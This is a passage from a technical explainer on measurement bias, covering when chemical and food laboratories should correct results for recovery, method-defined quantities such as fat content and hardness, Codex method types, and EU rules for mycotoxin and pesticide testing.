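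The user of a result can best judge whether its interval is narrow enough. Under *Calibration Guide No. 18* (2015) from EURAMET, the European association of national metrology institutes, a laboratory and its client can agree on a "global uncertainty" for a weighing instrument. This uncertainty includes the instrument's errors, so the client need not correct readings. EURAMET requires the interval to have a coverage probability of at least 95% over the whole weighing range, and lets the laboratory attach it to the calibration certificate without making it part of the certificate.

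Stating the bias and the standard uncertainty separately matters when someone else calculates with the figures, as with the ten weights whose shared bias added up. Klauenberg, Wübbeler and Elster (2019), in *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects*, examined the common practice of leaving a result uncorrected and enlarging its uncertainty to √(u² + b²). They found that the enlarged figure is not a standard uncertainty and should not be used in further calculations, so it does not belong in a calibration certificate. Their objection does not apply when the bias and the standard uncertainty are stated separately, as Phillips, Eberhardt and Estler (1999) had proposed to calibration laboratories in *Measurement Uncertainty and Uncorrected Bias*.

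## Chemical analysis since 1999: corrections too unreliable to apply

A factory usually knows its bias well and objects only to the cost of correcting each reading. By contrast, chemists can quickly divide a result by the recovery, but the recovery may be wrong for that sample. Horwitz and Albert, in *The Concept of Uncertainty as Applied to Chemical Measurements*, argued that the methods recommended for physical measurements do not transfer readily to chemistry. They wrote that most of the error in physics is a local bias that a laboratory can correct, whereas in chemistry most of it is random, and bias is hard to identify and remove. They wanted chemists to monitor bias by comparing results from many laboratories, so that each laboratory's bias becomes part of the scatter among them. Such a comparison can't reveal a loss of analyte that all the laboratories share.

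### Why a recovery can be wrong

Chemists in different fields treated recoveries differently, so a joint working group of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), ISO and AOAC International (an association that publishes methods of analysis) prepared guidelines. *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement* (Thompson, Ellison and colleagues, 1999) deals mainly with traces of organic substances in complex materials, such as pesticides in food. Laboratories got different results because their methods lost different amounts of the substance, and the results differed even more when only some laboratories corrected for the loss.

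The grain laboratory found its 80% recovery by adding a known dose of toxin to clean grain. Toxin that formed in the growing plant may bind to the grain more firmly than added toxin, and the solvent would then remove less of it. In that case the trial overstates the recovery, and the corrected result is still too low. The grain in the trial may also differ from the customer's. Reference materials for food, for example, often have to be dry, fine powders, and a method may recover a different fraction from them than from fresh food. According to the University of Tartu's *Uncertainty component accounting for systematic effects*, bias can differ in size, and sometimes in sign, even between varieties of apple.

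Recovery can also depend on how much of the substance is present. If the glassware retains a fixed 1 µg/kg, the method recovers 50% of 2 µg/kg but 95% of 20 µg/kg.

Barwick and Ellison's *Measurement uncertainty* separates these problems by treating recovery as a combination of three elements: the recovery of the method, the effect of the particular sample, and how well added substance represents what was already there. Each has its own uncertainty, and if the three are multiplied, the squares of their relative uncertainties add. Suppose the grain laboratory knows the recovery of its method to within 2%, recovery varies by 5% between kinds of grain, and the difference between added and natural toxin contributes 3%. The total is √(2² + 5² + 3²) = 6%, so the recovery is 0.80 with a standard uncertainty of 0.05. If the last two figures are 15% and 20% instead, the total is 25% and the standard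 uncertainty is 0.20. Repeating the same trial a hundred times would reduce only the 2% uncertainty in the method's recovery.

### The IUPAC guidelines

Thompson and colleagues listed five arguments for correcting results and five against, and cautioned that they do not necessarily hold in every case.

The argument for correction is that analysis aims to estimate how much of a substance a sample really contains. If a method loses a significant part of the substance, only a corrected result can estimate that amount. This argument is decisive if the measurand is the total content, but it does not apply to what chemists call an empirical method, which defines the measurand as whatever the procedure extracts.

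Correction also makes results comparable. If two laboratories recover 60% and 90% of the toxin from grain that contains 10 µg/kg, they will report 6 and 9 µg/kg unless they correct for recovery. They could agree without correcting if both followed the same protocol. But Thompson and colleagues argued that in the many fields where methods keep changing and no single protocol exists, only corrected results are equivalent.

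Supporters of correction point out that it has the same form as techniques chemists already trust, such as isotope dilution. In that technique, the chemist adds a version of the substance made with a different isotope and measures how much of it is recovered. The comparison is only partly fair, because this added substance goes into the sample being tested and undergoes that sample's losses, while a recovery trial on clean grain measures the losses from a different sample.

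The remaining argument for correction is that the uncertainty of the result can include the uncertainty of the correction. That is true in principle, but someone has to estimate the correction's uncertainty, and Thompson and colleagues called their own procedures for doing so tentative. They suggested testing at least ten different materials and using the standard deviation of the recoveries as the main part of that uncertainty.

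Opponents reply that added substance often comes out more easily than the substance already in the sample, so even a corrected result is too low. Suppose the true recovery for the customer's grain is 70%, not 80%. The grain then contains 12.1 µg/kg. The uncorrected result of 8.5 is too low by 3.6 and the corrected result of 10.6 by 1.5, so the correction still removes more than half of the error.

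A more serious objection is that the correction factor may not apply to other materials or concentrations. A laboratory can address this by determining a separate recovery for each kind of sample, or by including the variation between samples in the uncertainty. Separate trials cost money, and the variation may be so large that the correction is of little use.

Some chemists also worried that the larger stated uncertainty of corrected results might make a bad impression on people unfamiliar with analysis and so damage the credibility of science in law enforcement. Thompson and colleagues answered that the uncertainty stated for uncorrected results looks small only because it leaves out the bias. A realistic figure would be at least comparable with the uncertainty of corrected results and might be larger.

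A small departure from 100% recovery may be only random error in the trials, and correcting for it would add that error to every result. Thompson and colleagues therefore proposed a significance test, which divides the departure by the standard uncertainty of the recovery and allows a correction only if the ratio exceeds a critical value, typically about 2. The last argument against correction is that some legal limits assume uncorrected results.

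In the end they recommended correcting unless there is a specific reason not to, such as an empirical method, a limit based on uncorrected data, or a recovery close to 100%. They did not include an unreliable recovery among these examples, though they did not present the list as complete. They ruled out correcting for any part of a substance that the method can't extract and that recovery trials can't represent. In that case the certificate must state that the result covers only the "available" substance.

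They considered it even more important that laboratories state whether they have corrected a result, by how much, and how they derived the correction. Laboratories should determine the recovery whether or not they correct for it, so that others can convert between corrected and uncorrected values. IUPAC, ISO and Eurachem accepted these recommendations. AOAC International accepted the scientific principles but did not agree that correction should be the general policy.

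### Eurachem's decision scheme

Eurachem made the unreliability of a correction an explicit reason not to apply it. Its 2017 leaflet, *Treatment of an observed bias*, is for laboratories that still find a bias after they have finished developing their method.

If the bias is small, the laboratory should leave it in place, because removing it and correcting for it both take resources. If it is larger, it is best to change the method to remove the bias. The grain laboratory might use a stronger solvent. It might also add a version of the toxin labelled with heavier atoms at the start of the analysis and measure the ratio of the two signals. The University of Tartu's *Avoiding/minimizing bias and correcting for bias* explains that both versions then suffer almost the same losses, which cancel in the ratio. But labelled versions are often expensive, and for many substances nobody sells them.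 They can also be hard to distribute through the sample in the same way as the natural substance.

If the laboratory can't eliminate the bias, it considers correcting for it. Regulations may require or forbid a correction. Where they leave the choice open, Eurachem lets the laboratory correct if it can determine the bias reliably and if one method of correction suits every sample it uses the analysis for. The laboratory also has to establish whether the correction should be a fixed value or a factor. Eurachem advises against using an unreliable estimate of the bias to correct results, since this may even increase the uncertainty.

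Eurachem does not generally recommend correcting for a bias of unknown cause. The University of Tartu is stricter and says nobody should use correction to solve a problem of unknown origin. A laboratory that cannot explain a bias has less reason to expect it in the next sample. But if a method reads low by a similar amount on many different materials, the laboratory has some reason to expect the same bias with a new material, even without an explanation.

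The final condition is that correction must usefully reduce uncertainty. Eurachem considers a correction worthwhile only if its uncertainty is smaller than the uncertainty from leaving the bias uncorrected.

### The break-even rule

The GUM's case for correcting depends on the same condition, because correction helps on average only if u_b, the standard uncertainty of the estimated bias, is smaller than the size of the bias b. *The risk of bias in denoising methods* (2022) gives the mean squared error as the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Correction replaces b² with u_b² in that sum, provided that the error of the estimated bias is independent of the scatter of the readings.

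For the grain, b is 2.1 µg/kg. If the recovery has a standard uncertainty of 0.05, the correction contributes 10.6 × 0.05/0.80, or 0.7 µg/kg. With the scatter of four averaged readings included, correcting reduces the typical error from 2.1 to 0.8 µg/kg. If the standard uncertainty is 0.20, the correction contributes 2.7 µg/kg and raises the typical error from 2.1 to 2.7 µg/kg.

Dividing by the recovery also magnifies the scatter of the readings, which the simple rule does not account for. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physicists* (2016) gives a statistical example of the same effect. The variance of N readings, calculated in the simplest way, is too low on average by 1/N of the true variance, and the usual correction multiplies it by N/(N − 1). For readings that are equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range, this correction increases the typical error. With five readings, the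 error rises from 45% to 51% of the true variance. The grain laboratory would have this problem close to the lowest concentration it can detect. Even with a recovery of exactly 80%, correction increases the typical error if the scatter is more than 27% of the true content, though averaging more readings solves that problem.

A greater difficulty is that the laboratory has only an estimate of the true bias, b. Noise in the trials raises the average square of that estimate to b² + u_b². If the laboratory subtracts u_b² from the squared estimate to allow for this, it should expect correction to help when the estimated bias is more than √2, or about 1.4, times u_b. The usual significance test requires it to be about 2 times u_b.

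An example in Eurachem's *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* (2026) shows what can happen between those two values. A laboratory measured arsenic in 22 sediment samples from proficiency tests, in which many laboratories analyse the same material. The mean recovery is 0.917, and 21 of the 22 recoveries are below 1. A statistical test finds no real differences among the recoveries. On that basis, the standard uncertainty of the mean is 0.016. The mean differs from 1 by 5.2 times that uncertainty, so the laboratory has to correct its results.

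Eurachem also allows the laboratory to keep a separate term for variation between samples, although this overstates the uncertainty. The standard uncertainty is then 0.049, the ratio falls to 1.7, and the laboratory need not correct. But the ratio is still above 1.4, so correction would probably bring the results closer to the truth. Under the significance test, a laboratory can therefore avoid a useful correction by overstating the uncertainty from its own trials.

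### Correcting in part

So far the choice has been between subtracting the whole estimate and subtracting nothing. A laboratory could also subtract a share w of it, with w between 0 and 1. Leaving out the scatter of the readings, the mean squared error is then

(1 − w)²b² + w²u_b²

The first term is the bias that remains and the second is the noise that the correction brings in. The sum is smallest when

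w = b²/(b² + u_b²)

and its value there is b²u_b²/(b² + u_b²). This is less than b², the error without correction, and also less than u_b², the error with full correction. The table applies the formula to the grain.

| Standard uncertainty of the recovery | Error with no correction (µg/kg) | Error with full correction (µg/kg) | Best share to apply | Error with that share (µg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
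| 0.05 | 2.10 | 0.70 | 90% | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 2.10 | 2.70 | 38% | 1.66 |

Partial correction hardly differs from full correction when the trials are good, but is clearly better than full correction or no correction when they are poor. In the poor case, the laboratory would report 9.3 µg/kg instead of 8.5 or 10.6.

The share of the correction applied doesn't have to be exactly right, because any share less than twice the best one gives a smaller error than no correction. With the poor trials, any share up to about 75% is an improvement. The best share is zero only if there is no bias.

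The formula needs the true b, so the laboratory has to judge beforehand how large such biases usually are. It can't simply insert its estimate from the trials, because noise inflates that estimate and the share would tend to be too large. Experience with similar methods is a better guide, and it may not point towards zero. Suppose that similar methods have recovered 85% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the laboratory's own trials give 80% with a standard uncertainty of 20 points. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives the experience four times the weight of the trials:

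R = (4 × 0.85 + 0.80)/5 = 0.84

The result is 8.5/0.84 = 10.1 µg/kg, just over the legal limit. The trials are so poor that they get very little weight, yet the best estimate is still far from the uncorrected result.

Eurachem is therefore right that a laboratory should not apply an unreliable estimate as it stands, but this doesn't justify a correction of zero. A laboratory that leaves the result at 8.5 assumes a recovery of 100%, and it needs evidence for that assumption as much as for any other.

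With partial correction, two laboratories with the same reading and the same trials could report different results because their experience differs. Their results would then lack the comparability that correction is supposed to provide. This is less of a problem if both laboratories state the reading, the correction and its source, as Thompson and colleagues asked.

### Bias left in place

Eurachem found it hard to give clear guidance on a significant bias that a laboratory does not correct. Its leaflet lists three options, taken from IUPAC's guidelines: do nothing, report the recovery separately with its uncertainty, or allow for the bias in the uncertainty of the result.

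Thompson and colleagues concluded that when the measurand is the total content, a laboratory must either correct its result or quote a substantially larger uncertainty to avoid misleading its customer. They applied this even to a recovery that does not differ significantly from 100%, because the trials could not have detected a small difference. With a recovery of 0.80 and a standard uncertainty of 0.20, the grain laboratory finds no significant bias and may leave its result at 8.5 µg/kg. But the uncertainty of the recovery still contributes 8.5 × 0.20 = 1.7 µg/kg, so the laboratory should report 8.5 ± 3.5 µg/kg rather than 8.5 ± 0.6 µg/kg.

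Reporting the recovery separately preserves the most information. An authority that receives 8.5 µg/kg with a recovery of 0.80 and its uncertainty can correct the result fully, partly or not at all.

If the customer wants a single interval, the laboratory has to widen it to allow for the uncorrected bias. It can add the size of the bias to U, add the square of the bias to the other variances, or, as chemists have also proposed, widen the interval just enough to contain the true value 95% of the time. The table compares these methods for normally distributed errors and k = 2, where u includes the uncertainty of the bias estimate. A corrected result would have an interval of ±2u in every row.

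| Size of the bias | How often ±2u contains the true value if the laboratory ignores the bias | Interval that gives 95% | Bias added to U | Squares added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 84% | ±2.6u | ±3.0u | ±2.8u |
| 2u | 50% | ±3.6u | ±4.0u | ±4.5u |
| 3u | 16% | ±4.6u | ±5.0u | ±6.3u |

Adding squares works well for a modest bias but makes the interval unnecessarily wide for a large one. Adjusting the interval to give 95% coverage adds the least unnecessary width across the table, but it takes more calculation, especially when u comes from only a few measurements.

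O'Donnell and Hibbert (2005), in *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty*, used a simulation with 125,000 iterations to compare all sensible combinations of correcting for bias and widening the uncertainty interval. They counted how often the interval around a result contained the true value. Estimating the bias and always correcting for it was the best strategy, whatever the size of the bias. Among the ways of widening the interval for a significant bias, adding the size of the bias to U worked best.

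Their finding can be consistent with the break-even rule, under which some corrections do harm, because they asked a different question: how often the interval contains the true value. A poor correction moves results further from the truth on average, but it also widens the interval, so the interval can still contain the true value as often as it should. Someone who uses the whole interval can therefore accept an unreliable correction more easily than someone who uses only its midpoint.

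Frenkel, Farrance and Badrick (2019), in *Bias in analytical chemistry*, reviewed ways of treating uncorrected bias, particularly for medical laboratories. They found that laboratories often calculate the standard uncertainty of a bias with an incomplete formula, which may give wrong values, and proposed another. They also suggested drawing the probability distributions of a test result and of the reference value and measuring how far they overlap. Two normal curves of equal width overlap by 62% if their centres are one standard deviation apart, but by only 13% if they are three apart. They advised correcting bias wherever possible.

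Eurolab, an association of testing laboratories, warned in 2007 that no generally accepted procedure for uncorrected bias had emerged, and Eurachem considers this still true in 2026. Eurachem finds that every proposed approach has its own disadvantages, citing the review by Magnusson and Ellison (2008) and O'Donnell and Hibbert's simulation. Many laboratories nevertheless widen the uncertainty instead of correcting the bias, because Nordtest's handbook for environmental laboratories and an ISO standard for water analysis offer a simple way to do so.

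Eurachem's 2026 guide describes padding the uncertainty by adding squares when a laboratory isn't allowed to correct its result, can't improve the recovery and doesn't want to report the recovery separately. Eurachem considers this feasible only if the resulting uncertainty stays below a target. Besides the general drawbacks of padding, it lists a greater risk of wrong decisions about whether a product meets its limits. Adding squares would turn the grain result into 8.5 ± 4.2 µg/kg, which extends well above the limit of 10. The batch would still pass if the authority compared only the 8.5 with the limit. Eurachem warns that the decision rule may have to change when a laboratory leaves a significant bias uncorrected.

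## Tests whose result is defined by the method

Some tests measure a quantity that is defined only by a prescribed procedure, so the method itself has no bias to correct. The "fat" in a biscuit, for example, is whatever a particular solvent extracts under particular conditions. The solvent could miss some fat only under a different definition of fat. This differs from skipping a correction because of its cost or unreliability, where the laboratory still accepts that its result is off by some amount.

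Thompson and colleagues call a method rational if it measures an identifiable substance, such as lead or a particular pesticide, that other methods may measure equally well. They call a method empirical, or defining, if only that method can establish the measurand. The grain laboratory could use the same equipment for either kind. Its method is rational if it reports the toxin in the grain, and empirical if it reports the toxin that its solvent extracts.

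### Fat, hardness and the width of a hole

In baked food, some of the fat clings to starch and protein, and a solvent alone leaves much of it behind. The Weibull-Berntrop method boils the food in acid first, which frees this fat for the solvent. Suppose the solvent alone extracts 9.0 g from 100 g of biscuit, and boiling in acid first raises this to 10.5 g. A chemist could multiply the 9.0 g by 1.17 as a correction, but this would only predict the result of the acid method. The 10.5 g isn't the "real" fat content either, because solvents also dissolve waxes and pigments, and counting only fatty acids would give a third figure.

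A common test for dietary fibre has a similar problem. It digests the food with enzymes and weighs what is left, which misses some short-chain carbohydrates that manufacturers add to formula for older infants. Some countries count these as fibre, so whether the test reads low depends on the country's definition.

JCGM uses hardness as its example of a quantity with no unit independent of a measurement method. A machine presses a hard point into a block of metal, and someone measures the dent. A written standard specifies the point, the machine and how to operate it, and since there are several such standards, there are several scales. On the Rockwell C scale, hardness is 100 minus the depth of the dent in units of 0.002 mm. In JCGM's example, five dents have an average depth of 0.072 mm, or 36 units, so the hardness is 64. Steel this hard scores about 800 on the Vickers scale, which uses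 the size of the dent left by a diamond pyramid, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

Even the diameter of a drilled hole can depend on how it is measured, because only a perfectly round hole has a single diameter. Suppose a hole is slightly oval, 20.00 mm across at its narrowest and 20.02 mm at its widest. A micrometer gives anything between the two, depending on where the machinist places it. A machine that fits an average circle to many points on the wall gives 20.01 mm. The largest round pin that fits measures 20.00 mm. Better instruments would not make these results agree, because the methods measure different features of the hole. If hundredths of a millimetre matter, "the diameter" is an incomplete definition, and naming the procedure is one way to complete it.

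### Codex Type I methods

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two United Nations agencies, sets international food standards, which often depend on tests whose result is defined by the method. Its *Procedural Manual* sorts methods of analysis into four types.

| Type | Meaning | Example | How many Codex may list for one requirement on one food |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, defining | Only this procedure can establish the value | Howard mould count, the share of microscope fields that contain mould | One, with no Type II or III beside it |
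| II, reference | The method for disputes and calibration where no Type I applies | Electrical titration of halides | One |
| III, alternative approved | Meets the criteria for control, inspection or regulation | Volhard titration of chlorides | Several, but only alongside a Type II |
| IV, tentative | Traditional or new, with criteria still to be settled | Estimation of synthetic colours | Several |

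The limits in the last column come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods*. They follow from the idea of a defining method. If a drying procedure defines the moisture of a food, a different procedure can't measure the same value. Codex may list two Type I methods together only if both are needed to obtain the result, or if they are identical. Methods that different organisations have published in different words can count as identical if they have the same principle, chemicals, sequence and equipment.

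For Types II and III, Codex can set performance criteria instead of naming a specific method. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Appendix III. Amendments to the Procedural Manual* mentions recovery as a possible criterion. Recovery cannot be specified for a Type I method, because the amount to be recovered is not defined independently of the method.

The summary of changes in the current edition of the Codex Alimentarius Commission's rulebook, *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026), mentions no changes to the types of method.

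The International Dairy Federation explains the use of named methods with the example of butter, which the Codex standard requires to contain at least 80% milkfat by mass. Codex recommends a particular method for checking this, and intends Type I and Type II methods for trade disputes. Suppose the seller and the buyer each use their usual method, and the seller measures 80.3% while the buyer measures 79.7%. Unless they have agreed on a method, each can defend its figure indefinitely.

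Codex can replace a Type I method with another defining method or with a rational one, and it sets a date for the change. The quantity being measured may change on that date. If the new procedure extracts more fat than the old one, a product can cross a limit without any change in its recipe, unless Codex also adjusts the limit.

### The laboratory's own bias

When the method defines the measurand, Eurachem takes the method's bias to be zero by definition. Thompson and colleagues accordingly set the recovery to exactly 1 and its uncertainty to zero. Extractions still vary, but the scatter of the results already includes this variation.

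The result may still need an allowance for the way the laboratory works. Let D be the value that the procedure gives when someone carries it out exactly as written, Q the underlying quantity, and x the laboratory's result, averaged over many readings. Then

x − Q = (x − D) + (D − Q)

Once D becomes the measurand, the bias of the method, D − Q, disappears, but the laboratory's own bias, x − D, remains. Thompson and colleagues point out that laboratories may introduce systematic error by following the same protocol slightly differently. Eurachem tells laboratories to consider this bias even when the method itself has none.

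Suppose a standard requires laboratories to dry a powder for three hours at 105 °C and report the loss in mass, and one laboratory's oven runs cool. The laboratory finds 11.6% for a reference powder with an assigned value of 12.0%, a bias of −0.4 percentage points. The GUM's ordinary rule applies, so the laboratory should repair the oven or correct its results.

The assigned value has to come from the same drying procedure. If it were instead a chemically determined water content of 12.9%, the laboratory would appear to be 1.3 percentage points low. Only 0.4 points of that would be error from the oven. The other 0.9 is the difference between loss on drying and water content, and a laboratory that corrected for it would no longer be reporting loss on drying.

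JCGM's hardness example includes a correction of this kind. There is no international standard machine for the Rockwell C scale, so countries keep national ones. A laboratory finds its machine's bias by comparing the depths of the dents that its machine and the national machine make in the same test block. If its machine's dents were 0.002 mm deeper, the laboratory would correct a reading of 64 to 65.

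Defining hardness by a procedure still leaves some doubt about what the quantity is. In the example, the standard uncertainty is 0.55 units. The largest component, 0.5 units, comes from the national machine together with the incomplete definition of hardness. Without that component, the standard uncertainty would be 0.24 units.

### What a change of measurand buys

A laboratory can reduce its stated uncertainty without measuring anything better by changing what it claims to have measured. Clause 3.4.6 of the GUM gives an example. The Josephson effect lets a superconducting device produce a voltage that depends only on a microwave frequency and a constant of nature. In the 1990s physicists did not know this constant very accurately in SI units, so the CIPM recommended a conventional value. When a laboratory calibrates a voltage standard against such a device, the relative standard uncertainty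 is 2 × 10⁻⁸ if it states the voltage in terms of the conventional value, but 4 × 10⁻⁷ if it states it in SI volts. For a 10 V standard, these uncertainties are 0.2 µV and 4 µV.

JCGM explains that the measurand has in effect become a ratio to an adopted value. The constant is as uncertain as before, but its uncertainty no longer affects the laboratory's stated result. Two laboratories comparing their voltage standards benefit fully from the twentyfold reduction in uncertainty, because both use the same conventional value and any error in it cancels. Someone comparing electrical power with mechanical power needs SI volts and must use the larger uncertainty.

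The 2019 revision of the SI closed this gap by fixing the constant exactly. Based on the exact value, voltages stated under the old convention had been too low by about 1 part in 10 million. This is five times the smaller of the two uncertainties but about a quarter of the larger.

Clause F.2.5 applies when the laboratory keeps the underlying quantity as its measurand. JCGM considers the uncertainty of the method perhaps the most difficult component to evaluate, especially when the method's results scatter less than those of every known alternative, which also makes it look like the best one available. Other methods, some of them impractical or not yet invented, would probably give systematically different results that seem just as valid. Comparisons with other methods or laboratories also help, but often a laboratory has only its general knowledge of the physical world to go on.

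The drying test shows how the two clauses are related. Suppose a laboratory with a good oven finds a loss of 12.0%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 points. If it reports loss on drying, it needs to add nothing to that uncertainty. If it reports water content, it has to consider that heat drives off other volatile substances and may leave some tightly held water behind. If it judges that the water content could lie up to 1 point either side of its result, with all values equally likely, this adds a standard uncertainty of 1/√3, or 0.58 points. The combined uncertainty is then also about 0.58 points, more than ten times that for loss on drying, although the measurement and the reported 12.0% are the same.

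### What the decision concerns

The main objection to method-defined quantities is that they may not be what the user needs to know. Suppose a regulator wants to know how much lead a river will wash out of polluted soil over the coming decades. In the standard test, laboratories shake the soil overnight in dilute acid and measure the lead that dissolves. They may all agree on 30 mg/kg, with a standard uncertainty of 1 mg/kg, but the regulator still won't know how much lead the river will wash out.

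One reply is that agreement is valuable in itself, and that often there is no better-defined quantity for the test to measure. This is convincing for hardness and for butter, where buyer and seller mainly need a number that neither can dispute. It doesn't work for the soil, because the amount of lead that reaches the river does not depend on the test method.

The soil test can still be useful if someone has established how its results relate to the amount of lead the river removes. Suppose measurements at many similar sites show that the river removes 10% of the acid-soluble lead on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between sites. The estimate of the lead removed at the new site is then 3 mg/kg, with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 mg/kg. This is a relative uncertainty of 50%, compared with 3% for the acid-soluble lead. Like the grain laboratory, the regulator now has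 a correction factor that varies from sample to sample.

Such a relationship can also break down when people exploit it. The Kjeldahl method measures nitrogen, and food chemists multiply the result by a factor, 6.38 for milk, to estimate protein. Melamine, an industrial chemical, is two-thirds nitrogen, so each gram of it counts as more than 4 g of protein. In the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, suppliers added melamine to watered-down milk to raise its apparent protein content. The test measured the nitrogen correctly but overestimated the protein, which was what the buyers wanted.

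Two samples can give the same result under the procedure but differ in the underlying quantity. If the person making a decision would want to treat them differently, the decision concerns the underlying quantity, and D − Q is a bias that someone has to correct or allow for. Otherwise the defined quantity is enough. A buyer would treat two deliveries of milk differently if one contained melamine. An assembler fitting a 20.005 mm pin into the oval hole can't rely on the average circle measuring 20.01 mm, because the pin won't go in. The same criterion applies to AI capability scores, which testers obtain with a particular set of tools and prompts.

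The Codex Alimentarius Commission recognises requirements that a Type I method defines, and an inspector who checks one of these only has to follow the procedure. The committee that sets the limit still has to consider what the limit is for and choose a number that makes sense for results from that procedure.

The grain laboratory can't avoid its correction by renaming its result "extractable toxin", because the legal limit of 10 µg/kg applies to the toxin in the grain. If two batches both gave 8.5 µg/kg but one contained 9 µg/kg and the other 12 µg/kg, an authority would want to treat them differently.

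## Food and medical laboratories since 2001: rules that require or forbid correction

Regulators may decide whether the grain laboratory reports 8.5 or 10.6 µg/kg. Their rules for mycotoxins (toxins that moulds produce) differ from those for pesticides and for blood tests.

### The two sentences that Codex left out

In 2001 a Codex committee considered adopting the IUPAC guidelines on recovery. According to FAO's *Consideration of Harmonized Guidelines for the Use of Recovery Information*, the British delegation explained that laboratories often corrected for recovery when measuring aflatoxins, a group of mycotoxins, but that practice varied for pesticides and veterinary drugs. National laws also differed, which could cause problems in trade. A cargo of grain can meet the legal limit at export but exceed it on arrival if the exporting country uses a result of 8.5 µg/kg and the importing country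 uses 10.6 µg/kg.

The first recommendation in the guidelines was that results "should be corrected for recovery unless there are specific reasons for not doing so". The listed exceptions included empirical methods. Some delegations objected that correcting for every kind of food would be very expensive, and impractical when one analysis covers many substances. A laboratory that looks for 300 pesticides in 40 foods, for example, would need 12,000 recoveries. These delegations wanted to leave the decision to the chemists. Many others valued the guidelines but pointed out that processing and extraction affect recovery, and that recovery factors don't apply in several areas.

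Some delegations also argued that Codex didn't need the "best estimate of the result", only comparable results, and that laboratories could make their results comparable by stating whether and how they had corrected them. These delegations were rejecting the GUM's most basic reason for correcting. Their argument makes sense for trade, but the extra information makes results comparable only if someone uses it to convert them to the same basis. An inspector who sees only 8.5 on one certificate and 10.6 on another will think the certificates describe different grain.

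The committee recognised that the two sentences would make correction a general requirement, so it endorsed the guidelines without them. The Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted this version later in 2001. In the amended text, FAO's *Harmonized IUPAC Guidelines for the Use of Recovery Information on Analytical Measurement*, the first recommendation is only that laboratories disclose whether and how they corrected a result. Removing the rule also removed its list of exceptions, including the one for limits based on uncorrected data.

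### Mycotoxins and pesticides in the European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2782* (2023) replaced Regulation 401/2006 on mycotoxins in April 2024, though older methods can keep to the previous performance criteria until 2029. Laboratories must correct results for recovery "where appropriate and relevant" and state that they have done so. Correction "is not necessary" if the recovery is between 90% and 110%. The authorities reject a batch only if it exceeds the limit "beyond reasonable doubt", which means that the result, corrected if applicable, is still above the limit after they subtract U.

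Pesticide laboratories have more freedom. The European Commission's *Analytical Quality Control and Method Validation Procedures for Pesticide Residues Analysis* says that results "do not have to be adjusted for method bias" if the mean bias "is less than 20 %" and U is no more than 50% of the result. If the bias "exceeds 20 %", the result "can be mathematically corrected". These rules come from the edition that laboratories had to implement by January 2024. A newer one came out in late 2025, according to the nut and dried fruit trade bulletin INC's *EU: Plant Protection Products Update*.

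The grain laboratory's recovery of 80% is outside the range in which mycotoxin results need no correction, so it should report 10.6 µg/kg. If the substance were a pesticide, neither of the two sentences in the guidance would cover this recovery, because one applies to a bias of less than 20% and the other to a bias of more than 20%. The laboratory could report 8.5 µg/kg without correction if its recovery were 81%. At 79%, it could correct the result to 10.8 µg/kg or leave it at 8.5 µg/kg, because the guidance uses the word "can".

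The grain passes under both rules because the authorities subtract U before comparing the result with the limit. The corrected result of 10.6 ± 1.3 could be as low as 9.3. Correction matters for grain with somewhat more toxin. The table shows where rejection begins for a recovery of 80% and a limit of 10 µg/kg.

| Result reported | Expanded uncertainty used | Reading above which the grain fails (µg/kg) | True content at that reading (µg/kg) |
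|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | The laboratory's own, about 12% | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| Uncorrected | The laboratory's own, 0.6 µg/kg | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| Corrected | Default of 50% | 16 | 20 |
| Uncorrected | Default of 50% | 20 | 25 |

The default of 50% comes from differences between laboratories. In its *Guidance document on performance criteria for methods of analysis for mycotoxins* (2024), the EU's reference laboratory for mycotoxins (EURL-MP) examined proficiency tests of more than 750 combinations of toxin, food and concentration. The relative standard deviation between laboratories had a median of 22% and was no more than 26% in three quarters of cases. EURL-MP chose 25% and doubled it to get 50%. It did not want a higher figure, partly because even at 50% authorities can act only when a result is more than twice the limit.

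Mycotoxin laboratories may use the default if they are precise enough and do well in proficiency tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026), which applies from January 2027, will require pesticide laboratories to use an uncertainty of 50% (20% for copper) when they check whether a residue exceeds its limit, even if their own uncertainty is smaller. The regulation makes the guidance's principles for reporting and interpreting results legally binding, but requires correction for recovery only "if necessary".

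The default uncertainty of 50% is large enough to cover a considerable bias. It corresponds to a standard uncertainty of 25%. If a laboratory combines a bias of 20% with its other standard uncertainties by adding squares, the total stays within 25% as long as the others come to no more than 15%. This explains how pesticide laboratories can tolerate a bias that mycotoxin laboratories have to correct. But the default describes how far laboratories differ from one another, so it doesn't reflect a loss that they all share.

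The two fields also differ less in practice than in their rules, because some laboratories correct their results without calling it a correction. In EURL-MP's example, a method loses 20% of a toxin during preparation and another 20% of the signal in the instrument, so its apparent recovery is roughly 60%. A laboratory can instead add known amounts of toxin to toxin-free portions of the same food, take them through the whole procedure and use them to calibrate the instrument. The apparent recovery may then be close to 100%, even if the solvent extracts only 30% of the toxin. In that case the calibration has more than tripled the raw figure, but the laboratory still reports the result as "uncorrected".

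EU law can require a result that is too low. Some limits apply to the sum of several toxins, and any toxin present in too small an amount to quantify counts as zero. Suppose a food contains 2.0 µg/kg of one aflatoxin and 0.9 µg/kg of each of three others, and the laboratory cannot quantify any of them below 1 µg/kg. The total is 4.7 µg/kg, but the official sum is 2.0 µg/kg. The laboratory may not add an estimate for the other three, even if it has good reason to think they are present.

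### Medical laboratories

Medical laboratories usually buy their instruments, reagents and calibration materials from a manufacturer, which also determines how the instrument converts a signal into a result. A laboratory that finds its results are 5% low compared with a reference material may be unable to change them. In the United States, a laboratory that modifies a test approved by the Food and Drug Administration must establish the test's performance itself before reporting patient results, and changing the calibration may count as a modification. Elsewhere, regulation or accreditation may also stop a laboratory from applying its own correction factor.

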